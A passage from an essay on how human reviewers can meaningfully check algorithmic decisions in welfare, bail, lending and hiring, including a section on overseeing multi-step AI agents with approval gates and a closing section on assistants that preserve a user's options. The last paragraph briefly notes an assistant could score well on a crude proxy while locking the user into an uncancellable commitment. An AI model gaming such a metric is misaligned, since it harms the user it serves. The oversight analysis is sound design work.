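Accuracy is also not the only reason to hear someone. The baker's objection that the bank never considered her reasons still holds despite the evidence from bail and medicine. A hearing answers that objection only if what she says could change the decision.

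### What a reviewer needs

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. It lists four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They must also have a working loop of observing the situation, deciding and intervening, and enough variety in Ashby's sense, which includes time as well as the power to act. Finally, the goals of the people and parts within the system must not conflict.

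A welfare agency can meet these requirements while its reviewers do not. Suppose a reviewer's job is to find people whom the software has wrongly accused of owing money. She gets no feedback on whether her past decisions were right, she has only three minutes per case, which is too little, and her bonus for closing files conflicts with her task. The agency's managers may still be achieving their own goal of recovering money cheaply. Chin and colleagues therefore treat control as relative, so one group can have it when another has lost it.

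The first practical condition for a real review is information that does not come from the score. Hotline workers in Allegheny County heard the caller and could open the county's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these advantages mattered, and wondered whether workers trained after the program was introduced would do as well. The citations in Chanda's experiment were a poorer check because the same program had supplied both the answer and its sources.

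A reviewer also needs authority to depart from the score, in practice as well as on paper. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes officers who used a tool to decide whether to detain people. After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, it recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Supervisors then overruled more of the officers' decisions to release people. The software change had in effect changed the policy, and the people with formal power to make exceptions seldom did so.

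Finally, reviewers must be able to depart from the score without putting themselves at risk. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and that person commits a crime, everyone can see her mistake, but if she follows the recommendation and jails someone who would have come back to court, nobody will know. A lenient recommendation can also protect her from blame. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a natural experiment in Kentucky in which some cases came with a recommendation and others did not. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges expected less blame if something went wrong.

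Public scrutiny does not necessarily help keep decisions open. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed in the meantime.

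### How many cases can one person review?

Suppose a welfare agency's software flags 600 people a day for receiving too much money, 60 of them wrongly. If five reviewers each spend six hours a day on these cases, they have three minutes per case on average.

A full review takes 20 minutes: 2 to read the software's summary, 6 to check the person's payslips and 12 to phone her. A reviewer who has 3 minutes can read the summary but not check the payslips. If the summary contains only the figures that caused the software's error, even a conscientious reviewer cannot find it.

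The agency could instead review fewer cases properly. Let *R* be the number of reviewers, *T* the minutes each has per day, *N* the number of cases and *t* the minutes a full review takes. The share of cases they can fully review is at most

*R* × *T* / (*N* × *t*)

Here the reviewers can check (5 × 360)/(600 × 20), or 15%, of the cases. If they pick 90 cases at random and find every error in them, they will clear about nine of the 60 wrongly accused people. The other 51 will receive demands for money they do not owe.

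| What the agency does | Reviewers | Wrongly accused people cleared per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every summary | 5 | 0 |
| Reviewers fully check 90 random cases | 5 | about 9 |
| Reviewers fully check 90 cases with irregular income | 5 | about 36 |
| Reviewers fully check every case | 34 | 60 |

The third row assumes that 100 of the accused have irregular incomes and that 40 of them are innocent. Choosing cases well then helps four times as many people as choosing at random, at no extra cost. But this works only if the agency already knows where its software tends to fail, and it still leaves 24 people wrongly accused. Reviewers who are tired or who trust the software too much would find fewer errors than the table shows.

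At present, the software sends demands to the 51 innocent people because the agency has too few reviewers to check their cases. It would be better if the software could not send a demand until someone had checked the payslips. The 510 unreviewed cases would then wait, and the agency would have to hire more reviewers, accuse fewer people or accept a growing backlog.

### Overseeing agents

The problem is greater with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that engineers developed the usual models of oversight for classifiers, which give a person one output to judge. An agent that manages welfare cases might collect records, calculate a debt, write to the claimant and arrange to deduct money from her next payment. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's early mistake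 can carry over into its later actions and plans.

If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. A reviewer who sees only the final letter would have to reconstruct the earlier steps to find a mistake. Approving each step would require 20 approvals instead of one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests limiting what can happen without authorisation and directing human attention to the actions with the greatest consequences. The agency could let its agent collect records freely but require a person's approval before the agent deducts money. This makes better use of the reviewer's time, though she still needs evidence that does not come from the agent. The hotline, bail and hiring studies concern people judging individual recommendations, so they are at best indirect evidence about agents.

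### Testing the policy as well as the model

Some safeguards do not require a reviewer to notice an error in an individual case. One is to test how an institution's use of a model affects people, not only how well the model predicts. The randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend does this by comparing patients whose doctors have the model with patients whose doctors do not.

In the lung pathology experiment, researchers tested the same readers with and without AI in random order, so they measured the readers' decisions with AI help rather than the AI's accuracy alone. They did not track patient outcomes. A trial of a hospital policy would have to, because a more accurate diagnosis helps patients only if it leads to better treatment.

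The main drawback of these trials is their size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a simple trial needs about 390 patients in each group. Detecting a fall from 60% to 58% requires about 9,500 in each. Trials that randomise doctors instead of patients need still more, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Trials are therefore practical for large hospitals, lenders and government agencies, but not for small employers. They also take time, during which the software may change.

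### Granting some refused cases

A trial compares whole policies, but a lender can also test whether one group of refused applicants deserves loans by lending to a random share of them. Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 people a year because its model predicts that 12% of them would default, but the true figure is 8%. If the bank lends to 500 of them at random, about 40 will default, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 11% for the group's default rate. The bank then has good reason to reject the model's estimate.

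If the bank earns €500 on each repaid loan and loses €4,500 on each default, it makes about €50,000 on these 500 loans. If the model had been right, 60 people would have defaulted, and the bank would have lost about €50,000 by testing it. The defaulting borrowers would also have debts and worse credit records. Under the policy, applicants who would otherwise certainly be refused have a one-in-eight chance of a loan, even before the bank corrects its model.

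Releasing a random share of dangerous defendants would be much harder to justify. Researchers can instead compare lenient and strict judges, as Angelova and colleagues did, without creating new risks. But these comparisons provide no direct evidence about defendants whom every judge detains, and they are possible only because judges treat similar defendants differently.

### Rules that expire and appeals that change them

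An institution may keep a rule for years because nobody has a reason to reopen it. With an expiry date, the rule ends unless someone renews it. With a two-year expiry date, the hospital that denied ECMO to patients with a poor outlook would have to justify its cut-off again every two years and look for new evidence from hospitals that had continued to treat such patients. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to change goals as part of control, which supports this idea in general terms, but their argument is conceptual and they do not test expiry dates.

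Renewing rules takes staff time. A bank that has 40 rules and spends 50 hours reviewing each one every two years needs 1,000 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. Frequent changes also make it harder for people to plan, which weakens one of the main advantages of rules. And if the bank relies on its own records, a review may achieve nothing, because when a rule refuses everyone in a group, the bank never learns whether any of them would have repaid. Expiry dates therefore work best when the bank also accepts some applicants at random or uses outside data.

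Appeals can reopen a rule sooner. The law could have required the Robodebt agency to stop using averages after a set number of successful appeals on the same ground, until it changed the method or defended it in a higher court. The student with the false debt would then have benefited from other people's appeals.

This would cost the agency money if the rule was mostly right, since it would have to suspend collection from people who did owe something. Organised groups might also file appeals to block a rule they disliked. Requiring more appeals would reduce this risk but delay relief for everyone else. People who appeal tend to have more time, knowledge or help than those who don't, so the agency should also check a random sample of cases without an appeal. Robodebt shows why a duty to revise the rule might be needed, but not how well it would work.

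### Using different models

If lenders use different models, one may accept people whom another refuses. If a credit agency then records that they repaid, the lender that refused them can learn from its mistake.

A different model can be useful even if it is less accurate. In the earlier example, five employers used identical software that wrongly refused 200 of 1,000 qualified applicants. Suppose one of them switches to a worse program that wrongly refuses 250, but whose errors are independent of the others'. The total number of wrongful refusals rises from 1,000 to 1,050, but the number of qualified applicants who receive no offer falls from 200 to 50. The employer that switches misses 50 more good candidates, so it has little reason to do so voluntarily.

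Buying from another company does not guarantee different errors. If the new program wrongly refuses 60% of the 200 people whom the others refuse, 120 still receive no offer. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used one AI model to check another's work, raise a similar concern that models from different families may still make the same mistakes. A regulator would have to compare programs on the same applicants to find out how much protection using different programs gives.

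### Assistants that preserve options

The last proposal is for software that acts for a person instead of deciding about her. Engineers could train an assistant to value how many different outcomes she can still bring about, using a measure such as empowerment, as well as completing the task she gave it. If the baker asked it to find premises, it might prefer a lease she could end after a year to a slightly cheaper one she could not end for ten. An assistant that only predicted her preferences from her past might instead keep offering her options like those she had chosen before. With more options open, she could act against the assistant's prediction, which would give it evidence that the prediction was wrong.

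Flexibility usually costs money, and people often want to give it up. The baker may prefer the ten-year lease because it protects her from a rent increase, or ask for a savings account that she cannot empty on impulse. An assistant that resisted such choices to protect her freedom would be overriding her. She should therefore be able to tell the assistant how much flexibility she wants and when to stop protecting it.

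Keeping her options open may also reduce other people's. If her assistant reserved four premises until she decided, three other businesses might be left without premises. Researchers can calculate empowerment only in small simulated worlds, so an assistant for real people would need a rough substitute, such as the number of contracts she could still cancel. The assistant could then score well by keeping many trivial contracts cancellable while committing her to an important one that she couldn't cancel.
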